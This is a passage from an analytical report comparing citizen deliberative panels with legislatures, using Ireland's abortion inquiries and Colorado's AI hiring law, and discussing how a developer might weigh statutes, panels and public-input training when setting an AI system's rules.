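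With ten committee members per wording, a 14-point gap is not evidence of a framing effect, because one member changing their vote would move it by 10 points. Even a committee of 60, split evenly between the wordings, would have a margin of error of about 25 points. Single committees and most juries are therefore too small to test this way.

If the true effect is 14 points, a test with 100 people per wording has only about a 50% chance of detecting it, so a non-significant result is weak evidence that the wording was harmless. Raising that chance to 80% would take almost 200 people per wording. An organiser who can't recruit that many panelists can try out the wordings beforehand in a cheap online survey of 1,500 people. The survey would show whether the wording affects answers among people who have not deliberated, and the organiser could rewrite the question before the panel meets.

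To find out whether deliberation helped, the organiser should ask the question before and after the event, giving each person the same wording both times. If the gap shrinks from 14 points to 4, the wording seems to influence panelists less, although with 100 people in each group the change could be due to chance. If the gap is still 14 points, the organiser should publish both figures, because the 62% alone would not show that panelists who heard the same fact in different words gave no majority.

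The test also works for emphasis, but a difference in results then calls for a different response. Suppose half the panelists read about competition with China just before voting on a testing rule for AI, and the other half read about discrimination. If approval differs, the next step is to give a third group both passages. That group's answer is better informed because its members have read about both issues.

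Researchers who want to test legislators have to combine many committees, as Sheffer and colleagues did with three parliaments, or give each member many items, as Zelizer did with bills. If 20 members each judged 20 facts, with the wording of each chosen at random, researchers would have 400 answers. These would be less informative than answers from 400 separate people, because one member's answers tend to resemble each other. Researchers could use them to estimate roughly how easily wording sways that committee on average, but not to determine whether the staff memo's wording changed the vote on the hiring bill.

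## Abortion in Ireland and AI law in Colorado: the same question before both bodies

Occasionally a citizen panel and a group of legislators consider the same question within a year or two of each other. In Ireland, both considered the constitutional ban on abortion. In Colorado, legislators spent two years reworking the state's AI law, and during that time Stanford's lab put the law's proposals to a deliberative poll. The Irish case did not concern AI, but researchers compared how people argued in the two settings there.

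### Two inquiries into Ireland's abortion ban

In 1983 Irish voters added the Eighth Amendment to their constitution. It gave "the unborn" a right to life equal to the mother's, which ruled out abortion in almost all cases. Only another referendum could remove the amendment. Parliament set up the Citizens' Assembly in July 2016 and made abortion its first subject. A polling company recruited the 99 members to reflect the country by sex, age, region and social class (Harris 2018, *Bridging representative and direct democracy?*). According to *Perceived discourse quality in the Irish Citizens’ Assembly deliberations on abortion*, they spent five weekends on the subject between late 2016 and spring 2017. They heard from doctors, lawyers and advocates before voting.

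Their report went to a committee of members from both houses of parliament, which heard similar kinds of witnesses and issued its own report in December 2017. The percentages below come from the Assembly's *First Report and Recommendations* (2017) and count only the members who voted.

| Question | Citizens' Assembly | Parliamentary committee |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Keep the Eighth Amendment in full? | No (87%) | No |
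| What should replace it? | A clause giving parliament power over abortion law (57%) | Nothing |
| Allow abortion without a stated reason? | Yes (64%), with disagreement over the time limit | Yes, up to 12 weeks |
| Allow it for a serious but non-fatal fetal condition? | Yes (80%) | Not as a separate ground |

The two bodies agreed on the main point but recommended different constitutional wording. In the Assembly, 39 members voted to delete the text and 50 voted to replace or amend it. If six of those 50 had changed sides, the Assembly would have recommended deletion, as the committee did.

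Much of this disagreement was about what judges would do. If voters deleted the amendment and put nothing in its place, a court might later find that the unborn had rights elsewhere in the constitution and strike down a new abortion law. Lawyers disagreed about how likely that was. In March 2018, after both bodies had reported, the Supreme Court ruled that the unborn had no constitutional rights beyond the amendment, so the risk had been smaller than many people feared. By then the government had adopted the Assembly's approach, and that May 66% of voters approved the sentence "Provision may be made by law for the regulation of termination of pregnancy". An Assembly member who had known about the ruling in advance might have voted for deletion without changing her views on abortion.

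The disagreement over fetal conditions is harder to explain this way. Committee members may have given more weight to the objection that such a rule devalues disabled people, which would be a difference of values. Or they may have thought the rule would lose the referendum.

Dissent also took a different form in each body. Assembly members voted by secret ballot, so those who disagreed appear only as percentages. Three committee members who opposed abortion refused to sign the committee's report and published their own, criticising the committee's work, procedures and focus.

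### How complex the arguments were

*Measuring Epistemic Deliberation on Polarized Issues* (Suiter et al., 2022) compared the Assembly's plenary sessions with the committee's. It used the psychological concept of cognitive complexity, which is the extent to which someone recognises several aspects of a question and connects them, whichever side she takes. "Ban the software, because it's biased" is a simple argument. "The software misses fewer good applicants than our recruiters do, but most of the people it misses are from one group, so I'd allow it only with a human check" is more complex. Researchers measure cognitive complexity either by training people to score passages, often from 1 to 7, or by having a computer count words that tend to go with this kind of reasoning, such as "but", "because" and "perhaps".

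Suiter and colleagues expected the Assembly's debate to be "deeper", with arguments that covered more aspects of the issue, and "wider", meaning more accommodating of other views. They found that its members showed a deeper, more complex grasp of the subject. In a parliamentary committee, by contrast, politicians and experts tended to adapt their speech to the conflict and strategy of that setting.

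The finding about experts is the most useful one for anyone planning a hearing. Politicians and randomly chosen citizens differ in many ways, so a gap between them could come from the people or the setting. Experts were neither elected nor randomly chosen in either place, so if they spoke differently in front of a committee, the setting is the more likely cause, unless the committee invited a different sort of expert. A committee that wants a fuller explanation from a computer scientist might get one in a private briefing.

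The citizens did not necessarily understand abortion better than the politicians did. The committee began with the Assembly's report, so its members had less need to explore the whole subject aloud and could go straight to the recommendations they disliked. They also faced voters, many of whom wanted a clear position, so a politician who saw several sides to the question had good reason to mention only one. The citizens also had an advantage in the plenary sessions because they had already worked out many of their questions at round tables.

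Complex speech also doesn't prove sound judgment. The panelist who wrongly believes that loosening the hiring threshold would waste 400 interviews could weigh that figure against fairness, cost and the recruiters' workload. Her speech might score higher than one that only gives the correct figure of 105. And a person who has thought about abortion for 30 years may have a simple position because she has already considered the alternatives.

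Before the Assembly, Ireland held a Constitutional Convention from 2012 to 2014. According to Harris, it seated 66 randomly chosen citizens alongside 33 politicians. Researchers could compare how those politicians spoke there with how they spoke in parliamentary committees. If their speech was more complex at the Convention, that would be better evidence for the effect of the setting than a comparison between politicians and citizens, because the speakers would be the same people.

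### Colorado's two years of negotiation

The Colorado AI Act, Senate Bill 24-205, passed in May 2024. It would have required developers of high-risk AI systems and "deployers", the organisations that use them, to take reasonable care to prevent discrimination. A deployer, such as an employer with screening software, would also have had to assess the software's impact every year, tell applicants about it, let them correct wrong information and offer an appeal. Governor Jared Polis signed the bill despite what he called "reservations", according to the privacy group EPIC in *Colorado Legislature Again Amends Landmark AI Law* (2026). The Act was due to take effect in February 2026.

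Technology companies said the Act would drive AI developers out of Colorado. They objected most to the detailed disclosures about the risk of discrimination and to the process for reconsidering decisions, according to The Sum & Substance's *Working group reaches consensus on fixes to Colorado AI regulations*. A task force chaired by the Act's sponsor, Senator Robert Rodriguez, spent five months looking for changes that both sides could accept.

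The Artificial Intelligence Impact Task Force's *Report and Recommendations* (2025) sorts the proposed changes into four groups by level of agreement. The first contains a "handful of relatively minor" changes with apparent consensus, which the report doesn't identify. The last contains seven areas of firm disagreement, including which AI systems the law should cover and whether to keep the duty of care. The task force made no substantive recommendation on any of the seven.

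Rodriguez tried to amend the Act in the 2025 session, but dropped his bill when few of those involved supported it. The legislature returned for a special session that August with two competing proposals. More than 50 civil society groups backed one of them, the AI Sunshine Act, according to Government Technology. There briefly seemed to be a deal, but Kiowa County Press reports that it collapsed by Monday morning, with one side complaining that the tech industry had turned against the compromise overnight and the Business Software Alliance saying that the deal "fell short". Rodriguez then amended the bill to postpone the Act from February 1, 2026 to June 30, 2026, according to the Colorado General Assembly's text.

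A new working group began in October 2025 and reached a unanimous agreement the following March. Its draft bill, *Concerning the Use of Automated Decision Making Technology in Consequential Decisions* (Colorado AI Policy Working Group, 2026), is labelled "Version: KILO", and since K is the eleventh letter, there may have been ten earlier versions. Weeks later Rodriguez introduced Senate Bill 26-189, which included most of the group's proposals (Future of Privacy Forum, 2026).

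By then Elon Musk's company xAI had also sued to block the original Act, and on 24 April the US Justice Department joined the case on xAI's side. LawFuel calls this the federal government's first attempt to invalidate a state AI law. Three days later a federal magistrate judge paused enforcement at both sides' request. The replacement bill passed the House by 57 votes to 6 and the Senate by 34 to 1, and Polis signed it on 14 May 2026.

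### Who informed the task force

Unlike an ordinary legislative committee, the task force had only four legislators among its 26 members. The others included people from consumer groups and a university, so many of those weighing the evidence already had a position.

The task force's report lists 24 presentations. Companies, investors and business associations gave 14 of them, or 58%. Speakers on public-interest panels gave five, state agencies gave three, and a law professor and a think tank, the Future of Privacy Forum, gave one each. Business had a much larger share in Colorado than in Ban and colleagues' catalogue of congressional hearings from 1960 to 2018, where corporations (8.9%) and trade associations (6.5%) together supplied about 15% of the witnesses. More speakers doesn't necessarily mean more influence, though, and the public-interest side also had members on the task force.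 Four task force members gave presentations themselves. No speaker is listed as an applicant whom software had rejected.

The public-interest side made factual arguments as well as moral ones. A set of slides in the task force's files, *Transparency and Accountability in AI-Driven Decisions*, contends that AI is poor at predicting how people will behave and at tasks on which human judgments vary widely, such as hiring, where recruiters often disagree about who the best candidate is. That disagreement is a fair reason to distrust the software's score, but the slides leave out that it is also a reason to distrust the recruiter who reviews the score. The Public Interest Coalition added that companies have strong incentives to hide their use of such systems, and concluded that only "ironclad" disclosure duties would work.

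On some points the sides differed less about the facts than one might expect. BSA, the software association, had told legislators in a letter that its own framework for reducing bias used impact assessments to identify risks, so the industry saw some use in them. The sides disagreed about whether the law should require companies to do the assessments and who would see the results.

At the last meeting, in January 2025, members argued about trade secrets. Byte Back's *Colorado AI Impact Task Force Holds Final Hearing and Issues Report* describes business representatives warning that disclosure would help competitors and foreign adversaries. Concerns about DeepSeek, a Chinese AI company that had released a strong model that month, came up several times. Public-interest members replied that the disclosures were meant to show compliance with the law and would not give secrets to competitors.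 One could test part of this disagreement by listing exactly what a company would have to disclose and asking an engineer how a rival could use it.

The exemption for small businesses also mixed facts and values. The Act excused deployers with fewer than 50 employees from some duties. Representative Brianna Titone, the vice chair, thought a company's impact mattered more than its size, and gave the example of Pied Piper, a fictional start-up in the television series *Silicon Valley* with a handful of staff and millions of users. How many people small companies judge with AI is a factual question, and real data would have helped more than a fictional example. Whether an applicant to a firm of 40 people deserves the same explanation as an applicant to a firm of 4,000 is a value judgment. The task force's report gives no figures for the number of people affected or the cost of complying.

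### What the legislature kept and dropped

By 2026 legislators had an answer for most of the disputed clauses.

| Clause | 2024 Act | Task force, February 2025 | 2026 law |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| AI systems covered | Those that are a "substantial factor" in a major decision | Firm disagreement | Those that "materially influence" one |
| Duty of care to prevent discrimination | Yes | Firm disagreement | Dropped |
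| Impact assessments | Every year | Agreement on timing seemed possible | Dropped |
| Challenging a decision | Right to appeal | Firm disagreement | Right to ask for human review |
| Small deployers | Exempt from some duties | Firm disagreement | No exemption for size |
| Time to fix a violation | No general right | Firm disagreement | 60 days, until 2030 |
| Developer's and deployer's liability | Either could owe the full amount | Not on its list | Each pays for its own share of the fault |

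ArentFox Schiff's *Colorado Replaces Its Landmark AI Act With New Framework* explains that the new law drops the duty of care and the annual assessments, and Shook, Hardy & Bacon's *Colorado Hits Reset on AI Regulation* compares the rules on liability. A Taiwanese news report by 葉 (2026), *科羅拉多州新AI監管法徵意見 聚焦自動化決策技術責任*, mentions the 60-day period and adds that it does not cover intentional or repeated violations. Only the state's attorney general can enforce the new law, so individuals cannot sue under it. Penalties can reach $20,000 per violation.

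Business groups got rid of the duties they had fought hardest. Consumer groups kept notices, corrections and human review, and the new law also applies to small companies. The table therefore seems to show a trade rather than separate judgments on whether, say, impact assessments are worth their cost.

For a job applicant, the new rights are fairly narrow. An employer can meet its first duty by posting a prominent public notice that it uses such software, according to Zweifel-Keegan (2026) in *A view from DC*. Only a rejected applicant gets a description of the decision and the software's role in it, and 葉 reports that this must come within 30 days. The law then lets her correct her personal data, such as a wrong graduation date, but not opinions, predictions or scores. If the software scored her 41 out of 100 because of how she speaks, she has to ask for human review.

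### The law in December 2026

Neither Colorado law is in force in December 2026. The 2024 Act never took effect, and its replacement starts on 1 January 2027. In May, Davis Wright Tremaine's *Colorado AI Act Repealed and Replaced by Narrower Statute* (2026) warned that xAI's lawsuit could delay that start, but in late November Zweifel-Keegan was still telling companies to prepare for the January date.

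The task force could not agree on what made software a "substantial factor" in a decision. In the new law, legislators replaced the phrase with "materially influence" and left the attorney general's office to define it. In August the office asked for comments on a lower and a higher standard. If a recruiter reads every application but starts with those the software has ranked highest, whether the law applies to her employer may depend on the standard chosen. The House passed the law 57–6, but we can't tell from that vote which result its members wanted.

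The old disagreements returned on 26 October at a public hearing on the draft rules. In *Comments on the Interim Draft Rules Implementing the Automated Decision-Making Technology Act*, Crenshaw (2026) asked on behalf of the US Chamber of Commerce for narrower rules and at least 12 more months to comply. He complained that the state had published no quantitative estimate of what the rules would cost. EPIC and two other groups asked for stronger rules. The working group had agreed unanimously on a text, but the agreement bound only its members, and they had not settled what every part of the text meant.

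### The October 2025 poll

The Stanford Deliberative Democracy Lab ran its poll on the Colorado Act two months after the special session, in the same month that the working group began. It asked participants about AI in the workplace, health care and housing, about consumers' rights, and about the legal responsibilities of developers and deployers. These subjects overlap heavily with the task force's disputes. Like the Act, the poll covered systems that make predictions and decisions, not chatbots.

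The participants had no formal role in the negotiations and didn't have to reach an agreement. The task force, by contrast, included companies and advocacy groups, and its members had to bargain and mostly heard from people who wanted something from the law.

| | Colorado's task force | Stanford's poll |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Who took part | 4 legislators and 22 others | 202 people across the US and 52 from Colorado |
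| Who informed them | 24 presentations, 14 from business | Briefing materials and experts, in the lab's usual method |
| What they were asked for | Changes to the law | Each person's own opinion |
| Comparison group | None | 273 people across the US and 67 from Colorado |

The lab's summary page for the poll lists the subjects and the numbers of participants. The changes in opinion are in a separate final report and the arguments are in separate briefing materials, so the summary alone doesn't show whether the panel would have kept the duty of care. Someone comparing the panel with the legislature should compare the briefing, clause by clause, with the task force's slides. They could check, for example, whether panelists learned that the software industry's own framework uses impact assessments, and whether the section on human review told them that recruiters often disagree. If the briefing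 gave a cost for either requirement, they should also check who estimated it, since the Chamber was still asking the state for an estimate a year later.

The number of participants limits what any result can show. If they were a simple random sample, the usual margin of error for a percentage near 50% would be

margin = 1.96 × √(0.25 / *n*)

where *n* is the number of people. The margin for the gap between participants and their control group is larger, because both groups contribute some error.

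| Sample | Participants | Margin for one percentage | Control group | Margin for the gap |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| United States | 202 | 7 points | 273 | 9 points |
| Colorado | 52 | 14 points | 67 | 18 points |

Suppose 30 of the 52 Coloradans, or 58%, supported a duty of care. True support among Coloradans who had deliberated could be from about 44% to 71%, so the result would not establish a majority. Support in the sample would have to reach about two thirds for readers to be fairly confident of a majority. A difference between the Colorado and national participants would have to be about 15 points for chance to be an unlikely explanation.

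These are the best-case figures. The people who agree to spend hours discussing AI regulation are not a random sample, and no formula gives how far their views differ from everyone else's. The format is a smaller worry. *Technology-Supported Moderation in Online Deliberation* (Gelauff, Goel and Sakshuwong, 2026) describes a Finnish experiment that randomly assigned people to deliberate in person, online with a human moderator, or on Stanford's online platform without a human moderator. Opinions shifted by similar amounts in all three groups.

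The larger sample's views are also less relevant to this particular law. Colorado's legislators answer to Coloradans, who would live with the Act's effects, while most of the 202 national participants presumably live elsewhere. Their views would be more relevant to a federal law, or to an AI company choosing one policy for the whole country.

Another problem is that participants considered the proposals in the 2024 Act before the law that replaced it existed. The legislature later gave Coloradans something similar to the proposed notices and corrections but dropped the duty of care. A panelist who rates each proposal separately can give both human review and the duty of care 8 out of 10, whereas the working group apparently had to give up one to get the other.

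### Why a panel and a legislature might disagree

Suppose 70% of a panel supports the duty of care that Colorado's legislature dropped. Legislators might have the same values as the panelists and still vote for the new law, so the panel's result would not show that legislators care less about discrimination than the public does, though they may.

A legislator and a panelist might disagree because they have different information. A legislator who has heard from 14 business speakers may believe that the duty would cost a small employer $50,000 a year, while a panelist has read in a briefing that it would cost $5,000. (Both dollar figures are invented.) If the legislator would support the duty once both had the same figures, the disagreement was about the facts. In Ireland, the Supreme Court's ruling removed much of the uncertainty behind the argument over wording, but it came too late for either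 body to use.

Bargaining power could explain the difference too. In August 2025 Colorado's technology companies opposed a compromise that other groups accepted, and the legislature settled for a delay. By the following May, a court had frozen the original Act and the Justice Department was trying to overturn it. A legislator who wanted a duty of care could reasonably have preferred a weaker law that would take effect in January to a stronger one that might never take effect. Someone who wanted no AI law could have voted for the same bill because it was weaker than the existing Act. The lopsided vote is good evidence that legislators preferred the replacement to the alternatives they thought they had, but weak evidence of what they valued.

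Rodriguez's public statements give a slightly better idea of his priorities. In March 2026, before reading the working group's recommendations, he told KUNC that he wanted consumers to know they had access to the decision and "an opportunity to correct", and called these his "core values". The new law kept both. The duty of care may always have mattered less to him, or two years of negotiation may have taught him which goals he could still achieve.

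Legislators also have a different mandate from panelists, who answer only for themselves and can go home after the final survey. Legislators are supposed to represent people who disagree with them, including employers in their districts, and they will have to defend the law at the next election. An Irish committee member who privately agreed with the Assembly on fetal conditions could have left them out because he thought his voters would not accept them. People would disagree about whether that was cowardice or representation, and more information about the law or the technology wouldn't settle it.

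A private survey could separate some of these explanations. Researchers could ask Colorado's legislators which clauses they would choose if the governor would sign any bill and nobody would sue. They could ask panelists to choose between the 2024 Act, which is on hold in court, and the narrower law that starts in 2027. If legislators then restored the duty of care and panelists gave it up, most of the apparent disagreement would have come from the options each group was given.

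## Deciding how much weight each judgment deserves

A developer is writing the rules for an AI system that recruiters will use to sort job applications. She has Colorado's 2026 law on automated decisions, the record of its hearings, and a citizen panel's report on the same subject. She has to follow the law for employers in Colorado, whether or not she agrees with it. She has more choice about everything else, such as what the system should do for an employer in Ohio, or how it should respond when a recruiter asks it to search applicants' old social media posts. In those cases, both the law and the panel's report can serve only as evidence of what people value.

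### The case for starting with the law

In *Law Informs Code* (2023), John Nay, then a fellow at Stanford's centre for legal informatics, argues that developers should take society's values from its laws. He accepts that law partly reflects who has held power and so combines citizens' preferences imperfectly, but he considers it the most legitimate source available. Neither surveys nor developers' own beliefs provide an authoritative way to turn many views into one rule, whereas a court can decide what a law means when people disagree.

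Kolt and colleagues are more cautious. They treat legal compliance as a minimum for safe and ethical AI and expect developers to need other sources of values too. They also propose that AI systems use judges' methods of interpretation and legal ideas such as a trustee's duty of loyalty. These could be useful even if a particular statute misrepresented the public. Someone who copies a rule from Colorado's law into a system for Ohio, however, relies on the statute's content. Her reasons for trusting it would be that legislators face consequences for misreading the public, work in the open, and have already settled conflicts she would otherwise have to settle herself.

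### What legislators think the public wants

Nay relies on the first of these reasons in a second paper, *Large Language Models as Corporate Lobbyists* (2023). He considers polls a worse guide to citizens' attitudes than legislation because pollsters ask only about mainstream issues and the answers depend on wording and sampling. He adds, quoting the legal scholar Richard McAdams, that legislators "risk their jobs by defying public opinion or simply guessing wrong about it".

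That threat should make legislators try to read the public correctly, but they may not succeed. In *Inaccurate Politicians*, Walgrave, Jansen and colleagues asked 488 politicians in Belgium, Canada and Germany to guess what share of citizens would support each of about eight policies. They compared the guesses with surveys, and had 6,653 citizens guess as well.

| Who guessed | Majorities wrong, out of 8 | Average error |
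| --- | --- | --- |
| Politicians | 2.3 | 17.6 points |
| Citizens | 2.7 | 20.9 points |
| Random guess | 4.0 | 28.6 to 32.0 points |

Politicians misjudged which side the majority was on 29% of the time. Most of these mistakes weren't near-ties, since 70% of them concerned policies on which at least 60% of citizens took the same side. Politicians were about as inaccurate when they estimated the views of their own party's voters. These were prominent, non-technical issues, so legislators probably know even less about what voters think of impact assessments for hiring software.

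A legislature could still be right more often than its individual members. If each of 21 committee members has a 71% chance of being right about what the majority wants, and their mistakes are independent, the chance that most of them are right is about 98%. This follows from Condorcet's jury theorem, which McAdams and Dhammika Dharmapala used in a 2003 article to argue that a legislature's vote can carry more information than any one member has.

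The mistakes tend to run in the same direction. For *Legislative Staff and Representation in Congress*, Hertel-Fernandez, Mildenberger and Stokes (2018) surveyed 101 senior congressional staffers, who turn letters, calls and lobbying into advice for a member. Of these, 91% underestimated their constituents' support for background checks on gun sales, and 78% underestimated support for limits on carbon dioxide. Pilet (2023) reports that politicians in Belgium, Canada, Germany and Switzerland also think the public is more conservative than it is. Adding more legislators does little to correct the error because most of them share it.

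Staffers' own opinions were another source of error. Every Democratic staffer underestimated support for repealing the Affordable Care Act, Barack Obama's health insurance law, and nearly every Republican staffer overestimated it.

Staff whose members faced close races were generally no more accurate than other staff, although Republican staff in closer races did judge opinion on guns more accurately. This suggests that fear of losing a seat did not generally make offices more accurate. But the danger may have seemed remote, since none of the 75 staffers who predicted their member's result expected a defeat, and half expected a win of at least 23 points. Only 9.6% of the staffers invited took the survey, but those who did resembled congressional staff as a whole in most respects, though Democrats were overrepresented.

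A better defence of Nay's premise is that legislators who misjudge current polls may still foresee how voters will react once a law has affected them. That reaction could be closer to an informed judgment than a poll answer is. Walgrave and colleagues did not test this kind of foresight, because they deliberately asked politicians to predict survey results. But foresight can only constrain legislators if voters connect what happens to them with a vote in the legislature. Few people rejected for a job by software are likely to look up how their representative voted on an amendment about impact assessments.

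### Who makes use of an open process

Kolt and colleagues point out that citizens can write to legislators and comment on draft regulations, while AI companies mostly decide in private how their systems should behave. This openness lets the developer find out that business supplied 14 of the 24 presentations to Colorado's task force, and discount what she reads accordingly.

But people with money and staff are better placed to use an open process. Hertel-Fernandez and colleagues looked for the influence of donations with a list experiment, a method for asking about things people may not want to admit. Each staffer sees a list of statements and says only how many are true of them. A random group gets one extra statement, in this case about having changed their view of legislation after a group gave their member a campaign contribution. The estimate is

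share who changed their view = average count with the extra statement − average count without it

The estimate was about 45%, but only about 100 respondents were divided between the two lists, so the true figure could be much higher or lower. In another experiment, staffers were more likely to treat a letter as representative of their constituents if it came from businesses rather than ordinary constituents. A legislator could therefore follow a trade association while sincerely believing that she was following the public.

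Henderson, Hertel-Fernandez and colleagues found in *Conducting the Heavenly Chorus* that congressional offices seek out stakeholders' opinions as well as responding to the ones that arrive. If an office has many opinions on file supporting a clause, that may partly reflect whom it chose to contact.

Governments can also invite comments and then make little use of them. *Lost in Translation* (2025) examines official requests for comment on AI policy, including who took part, how governments prepared them, and whether officials showed that they had used the answers. Its conclusion is in its subtitle, "Policymakers are not really listening to Citizen Concerns about AI". Before counting a consultation in a law's favour, the developer should check whether any comment led to a change.

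AI could make the problem worse. In Nay's lobbying experiment, OpenAI's GPT-3.5 judged whether congressional bills were relevant to particular companies. It was right in 75.1% of 485 cases, compared with 70.9% for always answering no and 52.2% for the model released just before it. Nay then had it write on behalf of the drug company Alkermes to a bill's sponsor about negotiating medicine prices. The first letter mostly praised the bill. After he told the model to seek changes that would raise the company's profits and to give broader reasons for them, the next letter asked the government to consider research and marketing costs, so that prices would be "fair and reasonable".

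GPT-3.5 was a weak model by the standards of late 2026, and a company could now produce better letters about every bill in every state. Nay worries about this partly because he wants AI systems to learn values from law. If AI-written lobbying changes the law and developers then train new systems on that law, those systems will learn what companies used earlier systems to lobby for. Kolt and colleagues warn of a similar circle, in which AI systems help write the laws meant to govern them.

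### What a statute leaves unsettled

The third reason to trust a statute is that legislators have had to choose between values. Kolt and colleagues contrast this with Claude's original constitution, the list of principles that Anthropic used to train the model. Some of those principles conflicted, and the document gave little guidance on which should prevail. Anthropic tried to fix this in a later version. Law has rights, precedents and tests of proportionality for resolving such conflicts. For example, a job applicant may want a person to read her application, while the employer wants to save time. Colorado's law settles this conflict by letting her ask for human review after software has helped to reject her.

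The law came out of a bargain, so the developer can't take the missing duty of care as a sign that Coloradans, or even their legislators, think such care unnecessary. A missing clause is weaker evidence that nobody cared about it than a surviving clause is that enough people did.

She also can't treat the law's silence as approval. Kolt and colleagues observe that law is "often silent on consequential normative questions". Colorado's legislators did not write a rule for every request a recruiter might make, such as a request to search old social media posts or to word a rejection so vaguely that nobody will complain. Other laws may cover some of these requests, but many will be legal and still objectionable.

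*Alignment as Jurisprudence* (Caputo 2025) compares AI systems with judges. A judge starts from rules and earlier cases, but when these support more than one answer, she has to choose by considering justice, policy or principle. An AI system in the same position needs values that the statute does not supply. Even after copying out the law, the developer has to decide whether to write those values down in advance or leave the choice to the system.

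Sometimes following a statute to the letter would be a mistake. Legislators write laws for people and expect officials to enforce them imperfectly. Kolt and colleagues give the example of a self-driving car that obeys every speed limit, even in a medical emergency when the public would expect a driver to go faster. They also insist that a well-aligned system would refuse to carry out laws supporting slavery or genocide. The developer also has to decide whose law applies when the employer is in Ohio, the applicant is in Colorado and the server is in Ireland.

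A statute therefore deserves the most weight on a conflict among people who will live under it, if legislators debated that conflict on the record. It deserves less weight on related questions, even when its wording seems to cover them.

### What a panel can and can't add

A panel can take up questions the statute leaves open. For example, the developer could ask it directly whether a hiring system should search social media posts, and under what conditions. Panelists would have time to think and, if the organiser did the job well, balanced material to read. They would not have to worry about donors or an opponent's advertisements.

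The small size of panels, the usual complaint about them, matters much more when opinion is closely divided. Suppose 55% of the public would support a rule after deliberating, and two organisers each draw a random jury of 35 people. The juries would reach opposite majorities about 40% of the time. With two panels of 225, the average size of a deliberative poll, this would still happen about 12% of the time. But if 70% of the public would support the rule, even the small juries would disagree only about 1% of the time. The developer can therefore learn little from a narrow vote, but she can learn something from a lopsided vote in a small panel, provided the people who agreed to take part resemble the rest of the public.

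Panelists also answer to nobody, which frees them to say what they think but means that nobody can punish them for a careless judgment. The organiser has more power than they do and may be no more accountable. A company can choose a panel's question and never mention an answer it dislikes, or hold three panels and publicise one, but it can't treat a statute this way. It can make its panels more credible by announcing beforehand what it will publish and what result would lead it to change the system.

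### Deferring to people nobody chose

Even a bigger panel with an honest organiser would face an objection that the philosopher Cristina Lafont set out most fully in *Democracy without Shortcuts* (2020). Suppose 60% of the public wants a person to read every job application, and 60% of a panel initially agrees. After a weekend of discussion, support on the panel falls to 40%, and the developer follows the panel. An applicant who was not invited still wants a human reader. The developer tells her that people like her changed their minds when they learned more.

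The applicant cannot know whether she would have done the same. Two fifths of the panelists heard the same evidence and ended up on her side, perhaps because they share her values. Lafont calls it blind deference for someone in her position to accept the panel's conclusion. The panel's claim to speak for the public rests on its members resembling the public, yet the weekend is meant to make them better informed than the public, and so less like it. Voters defer to legislators too, but they know roughly what a candidate's party stands for when they vote, and they can remove legislators from office.

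Lafont would keep panels but use them to start public arguments, for example by showing that people who have studied a policy reject something most voters accept. Michael MacKenzie and Mark Warren had suggested in 2012 that people could treat a panel as a trusted source of guidance on subjects they have no time to study, much as they might a union or a newspaper. This seems reasonable when the public keeps the final decision, as Irish voters did in the abortion referendum. It helps the applicant less, because the applicant doesn't get a vote on the software.

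Her complaint has less force if the alternative is a rule that the company's staff wrote on their own. She did not choose them either, and a panel at least gives people like her some influence. Her complaint has more force if the company dismisses it by announcing that "the public" has decided. An applicant in Ohio could make the same complaint if the developer applied Colorado's statute to her, because she would be deferring to legislators she could never vote for or against.

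### A model trained on public input

Anthropic and the Collective Intelligence Project, a nonprofit, have tried using the public's principles to train a model. For *Collective Constitutional AI* (2024), Huang, Liao and colleagues recruited 1,002 American adults, chosen to match the population by age, gender, income and region. The participants cast 38,252 votes on how a chatbot should behave, using Polis, a website where people vote on short statements and add their own.

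Software sorted the participants into two groups by how they voted, and Huang and colleagues scored each statement as

consensus = share agreeing in group A × share agreeing in group B

Statements needed a score above about 0.72 to be included, where the score is the two groups' levels of support multiplied together. A statement with 90% support in one group and 85% in the other scores 0.77 and is included, while one with 100% and 60% scores 0.60 and is not. This scoring protects the smaller group from being outvoted.

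Huang and colleagues then trained one model on the public's principles and another on Anthropic's own, keeping everything else the same. The two sets shared about half their ideas, but the public's emphasized objectivity and accessibility for people with disabilities more. The model trained on the public's principles showed less social bias in all nine categories of a standard test and did about as well as the other at mathematics and language. Public input can therefore change a model without making it less capable.

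The participants had much less preparation than a citizens' jury or a deliberative poll provides. They got instructions, a page of frequently asked questions and 21 example statements, and Huang and colleagues describe no expert session or balanced briefing. The researchers excluded people who had neither read about generative AI nor discussed it with friends or family, because a pilot without this filter had produced poor data despite attempts to educate participants. The limited preparation is a minor problem for a principle such as being friendly, which people can judge from ordinary experience. On hiring software, the same method would collect the opinions of people who had never heard how many qualified applicants the software misses at each threshold.

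The scoring rule also favours statements that few people object to. "The AI should treat job applicants fairly" would probably pass easily. A statement that chose between equal interview rates and equal accuracy might divide the groups and be excluded, even though the developer needs help with that choice. Huang and colleagues acknowledge that they left trade-offs between principles to the model, and that these need much more human input. The principles deserve some weight as a record of what Americans broadly agree on, but very little as a guide to resolving conflicts between them.

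### Using the two together

The developer can use both records. If the panel wants more than the law requires, she can often satisfy both, for instance by testing the system for discrimination even though Colorado dropped the duty of care. If the panel would allow something the law forbids, she has to follow the law wherever it applies. Agreement between the two records should make her more confident, but less so if the same experts informed both.

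Some parliaments combine the two bodies. In Scotland, parliamentary committees have commissioned citizen panels since 2019. One in 2024 reviewed how the government had involved the public under the Climate Change (Scotland) Act 2009, and another that year considered drug deaths. The panelists make recommendations, and the committees can then question ministers about them. This partly answers Lafont, because voters can remove the people who decide what to do with the panel's conclusions, though those people can also decide to do nothing. A Colorado committee could use the same arrangement a year or two after the new law starts, asking a panel whether the right to human review has proved worth having.

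The Brussels regional parliament has deliberative committees that bring together 15 of its members and 45 residents chosen by lot. The first one met in 2021 to consider how the region should introduce 5G mobile networks, given their effects on health, the environment and the economy, and produced 43 recommendations. Like hiring software, 5G involves disputed technical facts as well as value judgments. The citizens hold a secret advisory vote on each recommendation. The legislators then vote in public, and must explain their decision if they don't support a recommendation that most of the citizens voted for.

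The available evidence suggests that politicians are unlikely to dominate such a group, even though they argue for a living. David Farrell, Jane Suiter and colleagues studied Ireland's Constitutional Convention, where politicians held a third of the seats. Their paper, *The Effects of Mixed Membership in a Deliberative Forum* (2020), reports that the politicians had little effect on the discussions or the results, apart from a slight liberal bias. *Can Politicians and Citizens Deliberate Together?* (2022), by Kimmo Grönlund and colleagues, describes an experiment in the Finnish city of Turku that randomly assigned residents to discuss traffic either among themselves or in groups that included two local politicians. It found that the politicians did little to harm the discussion.

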